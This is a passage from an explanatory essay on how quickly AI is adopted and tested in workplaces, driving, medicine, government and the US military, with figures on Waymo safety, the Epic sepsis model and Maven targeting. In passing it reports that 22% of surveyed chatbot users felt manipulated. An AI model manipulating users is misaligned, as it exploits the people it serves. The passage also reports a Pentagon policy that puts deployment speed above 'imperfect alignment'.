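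Such records show what people type, which surveys can't, but they cover only one company's customers. The St. Louis Fed also warns that researchers who classify chats tend to put too many of them into general activities, such as writing, that could be part of almost any job.

### Why the gains come after the purchase

The economic historian Paul David studied a similar delay in the electrification of factories. Electricity had little visible effect on productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's summary of the history in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay.

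In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts and belts carried power from them to the machines, so the machines had to stand along the shafts. Replacing the engine with one large electric motor brought little benefit because it left this layout unchanged. Once machines had their own motors, owners could arrange them in the order of the work. Production lines also gave workers more autonomy, so owners had to change how they hired and trained people. Each industry had to work out these changes by experiment.

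Many firms have so far used AI without reorganising work around it. In May 2026, 65% of employees in organisations with AI told Gallup that it had improved their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users spend less time searching for information and writing, but most report no change in collaboration or mental effort.

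Generative AI saves little working time overall because workers use it for only a small part of their jobs. If it assists with 6.3% of work hours and saves time equal to 2.2% of the total, the same tasks would have taken about 8.5% of current hours without it, so AI shortens them by roughly a quarter. Even if AI did those tasks instantly, the total saving would be only about 8.5%. Saving more would require firms to use AI for more of the work.

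The time saved with AI also goes to relatively few people. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults for *AI and Time at Work* and found that 9% of workers save eight or more hours a week. These workers account for more than half of all the hours saved, while 55% of workers do not use AI regularly.

Redesign can lower productivity before raising it, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm spends 4% of its working hours for one year on reorganising, which produces nothing to sell, and then produces 2% more than before in each later year. Its measured productivity drops in the first year, and it needs two more years to make up the loss. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI has had only a small effect on national productivity so far, and attributes the recent rise in productivity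 growth to causes that predate the spread of generative AI. A small effect so far is consistent with the early stage of a J-curve, but also with small eventual gains.

Firms may not have to wait as long for gains from AI as they did for gains from electrification, because software needs no new buildings and some gains come without much redesign. A field study cited by Brookings found that an AI assistant helped customer-support workers resolve 15% more issues per hour, with the largest gains among novices. In a trial with experienced programmers, they took 19% longer when using AI tools from early 2025, which are now far out of date. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to raise their firms' productivity by an average of 1.4% over three years, so even those who plan to use it more do not foresee a sudden change.

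### Did generative AI spread faster than the personal computer?

A widely reported study found that 40% of American adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while 20% had adopted the personal computer after three. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this comparison ignores price and hours of use. A computer was expensive, but anyone with a phone could open a chatbot for free. In August 2024, when use reached 40%, generative AI assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. They think generative AI may, by some measures, have spread much more slowly than the computer.

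Measured by the share of workers using it, generative AI has spread faster than computers did. Goldschlag cites census figures showing that the share of American workers who used a computer at work rose from 24.6% in 1984 to 49.8% in 1997. If all workers would eventually have used one, the logistic curve gives a growth rate r of about 0.09 a year. The same assumption gave a rate about three times as high, 0.28, for generative AI at work between 2024 and 2026.

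Computers could come out ahead of generative AI if adoption is measured by hours of use rather than share of workers. Generative AI took up 6.3% of all work hours about three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. In 1984, three years after IBM launched its PC, about a quarter of workers used a computer. To reach the same share of work hours, they would have needed to use it for about 26% of their working time, or about ten hours of a 40-hour week. That seems plausible for typists, clerks and programmers, but without records of how long workers used computers, nobody can tell which technology was ahead by this measure.

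Hours of use are also an imperfect measure, because an agent may work for an hour after its user spends two minutes giving it instructions, and the user's time leaves out most of that work. The number of users still helps in judging risk, because a faulty product can reach that many people at once. By that measure generative AI did spread faster, even if most of its users rely on it much less than office workers came to rely on computers.

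### How markets correct errors

Fast adoption is less dangerous when mistakes are minor and easy to notice. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved erratically in long conversations. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, its developers apparently had not expected conversations to last more than a few turns. Microsoft soon capped their length. Google seems never to have tested its Gemini image generator on historical figures, and it paused the tool's ability to generate images of people after users mocked the results. In both cases the public found a fault that testing had missed, and the company could change the product for everyone within days.

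Sellers have a financial reason to make such repairs. Suppose a chatbot has a million subscribers who each pay $20 a month. If 1% of them run into a fault and a tenth of those cancel, the company loses 1,000 customers and $240,000 a year. It will want to fix the fault if the repair costs less than that. Business customers can also leave, or build the software themselves. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of participants said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build the same thing with AI coding tools.

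But this pressure depends on customers noticing the fault and being able to leave. Brookings notes that the cost of switching makes it hard for firms to change AI providers or negotiate better terms. Consumers may also stay with a product that troubles them. Of the chatbot users Rainie and Anderson surveyed, 39% said they were growing too dependent on AI for answers and 22% had felt manipulated, yet weekly use kept rising. These users may think the benefits are worth it, but as long as customers stay, the seller loses no revenue and has less reason to change the product.

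The incentive is weaker still when the harm falls on other people. A worker who sends a colleague a careless AI-written report saves time, but the colleague loses time correcting it, and neither the worker nor the software company bears that loss. The harm can also spread across a whole market. Automated high-frequency trading probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. Investors who had never used such software lost money, and they could not put pressure on its makers by cancelling a subscription. Regulators then introduced new curbs, including circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far.

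## Medicine, driving and public services, where mistakes are costly

In medicine, driving and public services, AI can harm people who are not its customers, such as a cyclist hit by a robotaxi. These people cannot put pressure on a company by taking their business elsewhere, so regulators and courts ask for evidence of safety that the market does not produce. Collecting this evidence can take longer than inventing the technology, because the worst failures are also the rarest.

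### How far a car must drive to prove that it is safe

Human drivers rarely kill anyone on a given trip. In 2013, Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles and 32,719 people died in crashes, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND.

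The easiest case to work out is a fleet that never kills anyone. Let r be the human death rate per mile. If the fleet were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, its chance of covering one mile without a death would be 1 − r, and its chance of covering n miles without one would be (1 − r)ⁿ. When r is tiny, this is almost equal to e^(−rn). A spotless record becomes convincing once a fleet that dangerous would be unlikely to achieve it. For a claim made with confidence C, the chance has to fall to 1 − C:

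e^(−rn) = 1 − C, so n = −ln(1 − C) / r

To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles, self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. That distance is −ln(0.05), or about 3, divided by the death rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover it.

This is a minimum. If one person died along the way, the fleet would need about 435 million miles, because the chance of at most one death, e^(−rn)(1 + rn), would have to fall to 5%. Proving that a fleet is safer than human drivers takes much more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would have to drive for an 80% chance of demonstrating its advantage.

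| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles needed to match it | Miles needed to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

Small improvements are the hardest to detect. A fleet that reduced deaths by 5% would have to drive 215 billion miles to show it. By the same formula, a fleet that halved deaths would need roughly 1.1 billion. The death rate used for comparison also changes. The American rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, and better car design accounts for much of the fall since then. Developers also keep changing their software, and miles driven by an old version are weaker evidence about a new one.

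These calculations ignore everything known about the car except its mileage. A researcher who had revisited RAND's problem calls this unrealistic in a 2025 mailing-list discussion titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, because nobody would develop a vehicle without first taking many precautions. The researcher prefers to ask how much the driving adds to engineers' existing confidence.

Suppose a fleet is either ten times safer than human drivers or twice as dangerous. A fleet of the safer kind is about eight times as likely to drive 100 million miles without a death. After such a record, an engineer who had been 50% sure that the fleet was the safer kind should be 89% sure, and one who had been 90% sure should be almost 99% sure. How confident the engineer should be after the same miles therefore depends on the quality of the earlier tests, and the researcher warns that strong claims remain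 hard to prove.

### What simulation and minor crashes can add

Developers can create dangerous situations in a simulator far more often than they occur on the road. The robotaxi company Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

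This is good evidence about known kinds of crash, but weaker evidence about situations that nobody thought to simulate, or in which real people behave differently from simulated ones. If the same people design the simulator and the car, they can also overlook the same hazards in both. Kalra and Paddock recommend simulation, test tracks and pilot studies in addition to road testing, but expect some uncertainty to remain even then.

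Less severe crashes provide evidence sooner because they are more common. A few million miles without an injury can show that a fleet causes no more injuries than human drivers. Applying that result to deaths assumes that deaths fall along with injuries, but a car might avoid nearly all low-speed collisions and still fail to recognise one unusual hazard at high speed. Waymo counts deaths and serious injuries together because a count of serious injuries alone would make a system look safe if its worst crashes killed people instead of injuring them.

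### Waymo's record on city streets

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in RAND's failure-free case. Waymo says it still has too few miles to compare deaths in the areas where it drives. Its published comparisons for other outcomes strongly favour its cars.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
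|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row is based on about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance can noticeably affect a count this small. A standard 95% interval around three crashes runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%, which is a large improvement even at the low end.

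Waymo takes the human rates from police reports and mileage records for the counties where it operates. It excludes freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most, since crash rates vary within a city. It counts every crash involving its cars, whoever was at fault. About 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to include them. Without that adjustment, the human injury rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

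The human average still includes drunk and distracted drivers and older cars, so a sober driver in a new car would be a tougher comparison. Waymo cannot make that comparison directly, because nobody records how many miles sober people drive. An insurance study over 25 million miles compared Waymo with cars from model years 2018 to 2021 and found 90% fewer claims for bodily injury. The cities in Waymo's figures also get little snow, and the figures combine different versions of its software. Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but it has published its methods in scientific journals, and anyone can download the data.

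Waymo's safety advantage also varies by type of crash. It had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than expected at the human rate, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, which make up nearly half of its remaining injury crashes.

### The people who help the cars

When a Waymo car cannot interpret a situation, it can request advice from a person. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, when the fleet had 3,000 cars. They answer the car's questions but do not steer it, and the car can reject their advice. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a team in the United States that handles crashes and other incidents could move a stopped vehicle.

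Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies how often their cars need help from remote assistants, and all of them refused to answer (*Remote Back Seat Operators*, 2026). Waymo's staffing sets an upper limit on how much help its cars could have received. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and the fleet was driving more than four million miles a week. That leaves less than 11 seconds of assistance per mile, even if the assistants were always busy. This is too little time for them to have been driving the cars, but they could have been helping with a difficult moment on many trips.

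Remote assistants can also cause errors. A federal investigation found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. The companies had told Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo's crash record already includes the effects of good and bad advice, so it reflects the performance of the cars and their assistants together. That record may not hold if the fleet grows faster than the staff or if a power cut leaves hundreds of cars needing help at once.

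### Faults that crash rates do not reveal

A fleet of self-driving cars can crash less often than human drivers and still make mistakes that few humans would. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) describes how Waymo cars have been passing stopped school buses for more than a year. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, began looking into reports of this in October 2025. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

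Waymo said it had updated the software in every affected car by mid-November 2025, and it announced a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles that December. Most of the violations came after the update. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the repair had worked. A simple limit, like the one Microsoft put on its chatbot's conversations, can't correct how a car responds to a school bus.

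Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. A year later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Three cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and no car crashed at the construction site.

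The ban applied only in California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides in all its markets. It was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted its freeway rides in the state (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Days later, the company filed two recalls with NHTSA (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). The recalls covered all 4,488 of its vehicles, which could enter closed freeway lanes or fail to stay stopped when a police officer signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

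Waymo's whole fleet had the same faults because every car runs the same software, whereas a human driver who misreads a hand signal is only one driver among millions. Shared software also means that one good update can repair every car. Waymo's safety record on city streets is weak evidence of how safe its cars are on freeways, where speeds are higher and they have driven too few miles for a comparison. To return to California's freeways, the company must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes.

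### From a medical trial to a clinic

Medical software needs less testing than self-driving cars because doctors see many patients with the disease it looks for. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, usually asks for evidence before a company can sell a diagnostic tool. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor cite FDA supervision as an example of a safety rule that limits the speed of adoption.

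IDx-DR is one tool that has been through the whole process. It checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Clinic staff photograph the patient's eyes, and the software decides whether the patient should see a specialist. Its developer tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites. It detected about 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of the rest. In April 2018, the FDA authorised it as the first device to make a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image.

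IDx-DR was the first of its kind, so the FDA reviewed it as a new type of device. Most later AI devices have gone through a shorter process called 510(k) clearance, in which a company shows, often without a new clinical trial, that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had more than 1,200 entries by mid-2025, about three quarters of them in radiology.

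Once a device is cleared for sale, clinics still have to buy cameras, train staff and find a way to get paid. A specific billing code for AI tests for diabetic retinopathy arrived only in 2021. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu et al., 2023) found only about 15,000 claims for these tests between 2018 and mid-2023. Some 38 million Americans have diabetes, and most of them should have their eyes examined every year or two. Insurance claims miss tools that hospitals use without billing separately, which is common in radiology, but for this test the gap between approval and routine use was clearly large.

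### How the sepsis predictor failed

Hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis predictor much faster than clinics adopted IDx-DR. The predictor did not need FDA clearance, and hospitals that already used Epic's electronic records could switch it on within the same software. Hundreds of hospitals had it before outside researchers published a large test.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a sepsis prediction tool on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. About 66 of every 1,000 stays involved sepsis. The tool raised an alert in about 181, but only 22 of those were real cases, so about seven in eight alerts were false alarms. It missed the other 44 cases.

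Epic's own tests had shown much better results, partly because the model used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. Old records of patients with sepsis usually contain such an order, but a warning is most useful before anyone suspects an infection, when no antibiotics have been ordered. Epic changed the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data.

False alerts also made the correct ones less useful. If checking an alert takes five minutes, the 159 false alerts in every 1,000 stays take up more than 13 hours of staff time, and doctors may start to ignore the tool. Missed cases are harder to notice because staff receive no alert. To find them, researchers had to go through thousands of records and establish which patients had had sepsis.

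### Why note-taking spread faster

Doctors were quicker to accept AI that writes their notes. These tools record a conversation with a patient and draft an entry for the medical record. *Adoption of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Poon et al., 2025) surveyed 43 American health systems. Note-writing was the only use of AI in the survey that all of them had at least begun to develop, test or use, and 53% reported a high degree of success with it. Many had also installed AI for reading scans, but far fewer considered it very successful.

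Doctors can check an AI-drafted note more easily than an AI prediction. The doctor was in the room, reads the draft within minutes and can delete a symptom that the patient never mentioned. If the draft is useless, the doctor can type the note as before. A sepsis prediction concerns something nobody has seen yet, and its accuracy may become clear only after the patient gets worse.

Doctors also notice the time that note-writing tools save them, while the benefit of an accurate prediction goes to patients and shows up only in statistics. But an invented allergy or a missing dose in a note can affect treatment months later if a tired doctor approves the draft without reading it carefully. The safety of these tools depends on doctors checking the drafts, which they become less likely to do as they come to trust the tools.

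### AI in US federal agencies

Government agencies face many of the same difficulties as hospitals, and they must also work within public budgets and procurement rules. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) examined the lists of AI uses that American agencies must publish. In 2025, 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses, 69% more than in 2024 and five times as many as in 2023. Part of the increase comes from clearer reporting rules. The Department of Defense and some intelligence agencies do not have to report.

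Nearly 60% of the AI uses whose status agencies gave were still pilots or had not yet begun operating. Five large agencies accounted for more than half of all reported uses, and the 11 small agencies that reported had 60 in total.

Brookings' interviews with government technologists and its study of job advertisements help to explain the delay. Fewer than 3% of the technical jobs the government has advertised since 2016 mentioned AI. Staff may avoid experiments unless a senior official protects them. An agency that wants to survey its users may wait six to nine months for approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act. The budget process starts a year and a half before the money becomes available. If the length of software tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it will grow more than twentyfold in that time, so the agency has to request money before it knows what the technology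 will be able to do.

Agencies that adopt AI slowly do not necessarily adopt it carefully. They classified 445 of their AI uses in 2025 as "high-impact", meaning that the output is the main basis for a decision with serious consequences. Agencies must report how they test and monitor these systems and how people can appeal. They left out some of that information for more than 85% of the high-impact systems already in operation. They may have run tests that they did not report, but outsiders cannot check.

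Agencies also apply the high-impact label differently. Within the Department of Homeland Security, Immigration and Customs Enforcement decided that systems were not high-impact if their output was not the principal basis for a decision, but Customs and Border Protection gave similar systems the label. Between 2024 and 2025, agencies removed 32 uses from the category that requires extra safeguards, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice.

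Many consequential decisions do not involve recent AI. In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a list they helped compile of about 50 ways organisations use machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime or a parent will mistreat a child. Most rely on decades-old statistical methods, usually regression, which adds up a few weighted facts about a person. They attribute this mainly to safety, since complex models are harder to test for every situation. Simple models are also cheap and easy to explain to a judge. But they can still be wrong, and a simple rule can do enormous damage when an agency applies it to everyone.

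### Australia's unlawful debts

Brookings mentions a failed Australian scheme, which became known as Robodebt, that caused severe financial and psychological hardship. Australians on benefits reported their earnings every two weeks. The government's computers simply divided each person's annual income, taken from tax records, by 26 and compared the result with those reports. If the average was higher, the system could demand repayment.

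Averaging only works for people with steady incomes. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 between July and December, then lost the job and claimed benefits from January to June, truthfully reporting no earnings. The system spread the A$26,000 over the whole year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person appeared to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. Officials had previously checked such mismatches with employers. Under the new system, recipients had to prove they had reported their income correctly, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

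The scheme started sending notices on a large scale in 2016. In March 2017, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled that an averaged income could not establish a debt. The government did not appeal, but it kept relying on averages alone until November 2019, shortly before it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated this way was invalid. In 2020, it promised to refund A$721 million. A royal commission published its findings in July 2023, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

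Officials kept sending demands for 32 months after the first ruling against the method, and victims were still waiting for compensation nine years after the scheme began. Anyone with an irregular income could see the error, but each person saw only one wrong letter, and many paid because they assumed the government was right. The agency that could have stopped the scheme was collecting the money, and people on benefits could not switch to another welfare agency.

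### Three trials of AI tutors

Schools have more time to correct a mistake, but they may need a whole term to notice it. Three randomised trials reported in 2026 reached different results. In Sierra Leone, eight weeks of teacher-led use of Google's Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress there, and stronger students gained most (Google DeepMind, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*). *One Click Away*, by Oreopoulos and Low, studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used the Khan Academy learning site with an AI tutor. Students seldom used the tutor, and the gains were small and similar to those from the site without it. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, by Liu and colleagues, found that access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations in a trial with 30 instructors at an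 American university.

Supervision may explain some of the difference, since teachers led the sessions in Sierra Leone. But the trials also differed in the students' age, the subject, the software and the teaching students would otherwise have received. A school that buys an AI tutor because of one trial could easily get results more like those of another.

### The cost of delay

Delaying a new system protects people if it is worse than what they would otherwise use, but leaves them exposed to the older danger if it is better. Kalra and Paddock point out that a test can approve a car that is more dangerous than human drivers, or fail to recognise a safer one and so prolong the risks of human driving.

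Waymo's figures suggest that delaying a good self-driving system does substantial harm. Waymo estimates that its cars prevent about one serious-injury crash every eight days when they drive four million miles a week. At that rate, if the cars stopped for a year and average human drivers covered the same miles, there would be about 46 more serious-injury crashes. The number would be lower if passengers took a bus or had unusually careful drivers. Officials still have more reason to fear approving a bad system than delaying a good one, because a person injured by a robotaxi can be identified and can sue, while nobody would know which crash victims a robotaxi would have spared.

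Waymo also cites modelling by RAND in which releasing driverless cars that are only slightly safer than people prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This holds only if the cars are already safer when released, which is hard to prove. Suppose a new service will either match Waymo's record or have serious crashes at twice the rate of human drivers. Over 208 million miles a year, it would prevent about 42 serious crashes in the first case and add about 44 in the second. Releasing it at that scale reduces expected harm only if the chance that it matches Waymo's record exceeds about 51%.

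A regulator can improve those odds by starting with a small fleet and expanding it as evidence comes in. At a tenth of the scale, the dangerous version would add four or five serious crashes a year instead of 44, and minor crashes would give an earlier warning. Keeping the fleet off the road would produce no new road evidence. Kalra and Paddock recommend this kind of adaptive regulation, in which the rules change as pilot studies produce more evidence.

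Whether stopping or delaying an AI system makes people safer can depend on where it is used, even for the same car. Stopping Waymo on city streets would probably lead to more injuries, but nobody has published the figures needed to say the same about freeways, where its cars have driven into construction zones. Testing the sepsis tool on a few wards first would have done patients little harm, because it missed most cases anyway. Australia would have lost nothing by having staff continue to check income. But a diabetic who waits years for an eye test can permanently lose sight, and an agency's wait for its next budget makes people safer only if the agency uses the time to test the system.

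## How armed forces adopt AI

Regulators can keep a robotaxi off the freeway until its maker shows that it is safe. Armed forces mostly test and approve their own systems, so they could in principle adopt AI much sooner. Researchers disagree about whether they do.

Sullivan (2026), who teaches law at the US Army's academy at West Point, argues in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology* that armed forces are rushing to adopt AI while most civilian institutions adopt it gradually. Steckler (2026), a former Army aviation officer, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*. The paper describes eight kinds of barrier that slow American forces and finds that AI has not yet changed how they fight.

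Sullivan argues that rivalry pushes armed forces to adopt AI quickly. An army that waits for better evidence may face an enemy that already uses AI, whereas a hospital that waits a year loses little, and patients can sue if an untested product harms them. Neither side in a military rivalry knows how much AI will help, so each prepares for the worst case and fields systems early. An army also suffers less from its mistakes than a firm would, because taxpayers pay for failed projects and civilians near the fighting bear much of the harm. Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to find out how well the systems work.

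One striking piece of evidence for this is that Israeli forces went from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day after they introduced AI tools. The Pentagon's AI contracts are weaker evidence. In mid-2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic instead of choosing one of them. Sullivan interprets this as a sign that the Pentagon will accept losses no business would, but the four contracts together come to less than 0.1% of annual US defence spending of roughly $1 trillion, so the Pentagon could afford to hedge.

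Rivalry pushes states to adopt AI, but officers, procurement offices and members of Congress make most of the decisions about what to adopt, and their incentives can discourage adoption. According to Steckler, the promotion system tends to reward officers for avoiding failure, so a commander has more to lose from trying a new system than from keeping a familiar one.

Sullivan and Steckler also study different things. Sullivan writes mostly about software that runs on computers and networks armed forces already have. Steckler's main case is autonomous drones, which Steckler describes as among the hardest applications of military AI.

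### A chatbot for three million people

The Pentagon's AI portal, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025, 54 days after the order to launch it. CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026) reports that the portal had 1.7 million active users by August 2026 and that they had built 100,000 AI agents for their own jobs. CNAS is a think tank, but Joshua Marcuse, who wrote the essay, worked on GenAI.mil at Google, which supplies some of the portal's models.

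Counts of the portal's users conflict. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) reported 1.5 million daily users in June. In September, a Pentagon official said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal at some point and that about half a million used generative AI almost every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). At about the same time, another official told Graham that the portal had more than 2 million weekly users, which is impossible if only 1.7 million people had ever used it. The 1.7 million figure was probably out of date, since CNAS had published the same number before the portal added ChatGPT and Grok. The June figure probably counted everyone who had ever logged in.

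Access spread fast. The official in Harper's report said about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI in January 2025. On the logistic curve, growth from 80,000 to 1.7 million out of 3 million people in 20 months gives an r of about 2.3 a year, eight times the rate for generative AI among American workers. This exaggerates the difference, because the 2025 figure covers people who were using AI, while the 2026 figure includes anyone who had tried the portal at least once.

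Frequent use is much less remarkable. The half a million frequent users are 17% of the Pentagon's workforce, close to the 16% of all American employees who told Gallup that they used AI daily at work. By this measure, the military has caught up with civilian workplaces but not overtaken them. CNAS also reports that users had processed about 11 million documents, which is six or seven per user over more than half a year. Many chats involve no document, but this count gives no reason to think that most users have reorganised their work around AI. Vincent mentions filling out travel forms as one use.

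Software has physical limits too. At the conference Harper covered, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the department lacks the computing capacity to put AI into everything and needs to match the size of its models to their tasks.

### The 30-day rule

On January 9, 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a new AI strategy that made speed official policy. The strategy describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" (Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, 2026). Hegseth ordered staff to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release and to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment".

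The strategy also pressures offices that might resist. A Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set in law. If an office refuses the Pentagon AI chief's request for data, it has seven days to justify the refusal. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review. Hegseth also launched seven "pace-setting projects", including GenAI.mil, AI agents for managing battles, and a project to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".

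The Pentagon has met the 30-day rule in some cases and missed it badly in others. CNAS reports that Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash to the public and to the Pentagon on the same day, May 19, 2026. Officials said in December 2025 that ChatGPT and Grok would soon join the portal, but neither did until August 31, almost nine months later. Anthropic's Claude never joined because the company and the Pentagon disagreed about limits on its use. A supplier already on the portal can evidently update its model within a day, while a new one can spend months in security testing and negotiations.

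METR estimates that AI models' time horizons, the length of tasks they can complete, double every 131 days. At that rate, a model 30 days behind the newest one would handle tasks about 15% shorter, and a model nine months behind would handle tasks only about a quarter as long.

Meeting the deadline leaves little time to find out how a model fails. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, point out that the Pentagon used to buy AI that did one task and didn't change, so it could test each system once. General-purpose models do many tasks and change constantly. In May 2026 the department raised the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in the staff and facilities that evaluate models. Kane and Chaudhry argue that hasty testing can eventually slow adoption, because operators who do not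 know a model's weaknesses may stop using it.

The projects meant to set the pace are also behind schedule. Hegseth wanted the first demonstrations within six months, by July. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the department missed that deadline and had published nothing about the projects' status by mid-August.

### Maven and the pace of targeting

The clearest support for Sullivan is Maven, a program the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in images and video. The software company Palantir makes the current version, the Maven Smart System, which helps staff choose and prioritise targets. More than 100,000 personnel use it, according to an official Harper cites.

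Steckler cites an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, on how much Maven has sped up this work. Staff once processed fewer than 100 targets a day. Computer vision, which recognises objects in images, raised the number to 1,000. The Pentagon then added Claude, which streamlined the operators' work, and the number rose to 5,000. These figures are second-hand, and it is unclear how thoroughly a target must be checked to count as processed.

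American forces used Maven with Claude in the war with Iran that began in February 2026. Kane and Chaudhry report that the system helped generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and that American forces carried out 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day. At 5,000 targets a day, staff could have processed targets for the entire campaign in less than three days. Finding targets therefore probably no longer limited the pace of strikes. Aircraft, munitions and the people who approve strikes would have mattered more.

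Faster processing also leaves less time for each decision. A team of 200 people who work ten hours a day can spend 20 hours of labour on each target if there are 100 a day, but only 24 minutes if there are 5,000. This may be enough if the software has done most of the work correctly. But Kane and Chaudhry warn that operators may defer too readily to a fluent recommendation with precise coordinates, which would weaken the human check just as the number of targets grows.

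### Whether faster strikes changed the war

Steckler concludes that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of American air strikes in Iran but did not bring strategic success. Steckler compares the campaign with the Vietnam War, in which American forces flew hundreds of thousands of attack sorties, a number that turned out to be a poor measure of progress. The White House, by contrast, said in April that the operation had crushed the Iranian threat.

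Target counts cannot settle this disagreement. They measure how much an air force does, while strategic success means that the enemy gives up something it was fighting for. An army can destroy many targets that are the wrong ones or that the enemy can replace. Kane and Chaudhry note that the opening in Iran was more than twice as fast as that of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In that invasion, American troops took Baghdad in about three weeks but then fought an insurgency for years.

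The campaign might also have gone worse without Maven. This can't be tested, and the Pentagon keeps most of the relevant records secret. The evidence does support the narrower conclusion that AI removed a bottleneck in one part of the air campaign while the other parts stayed much the same. That conclusion fits Sullivan's account of speed and Steckler's account of transformation equally well.

### Hundreds of drones instead of thousands

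American forces have had much more trouble adopting autonomous machines. In 2023 the Biden administration started the Replicator Initiative to deliver several thousand autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblades, drones that crash into their target and explode. Switchblades cost about $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. Ukraine uses about 9,000 drones a day, so even the full number planned would have lasted it less than a day.

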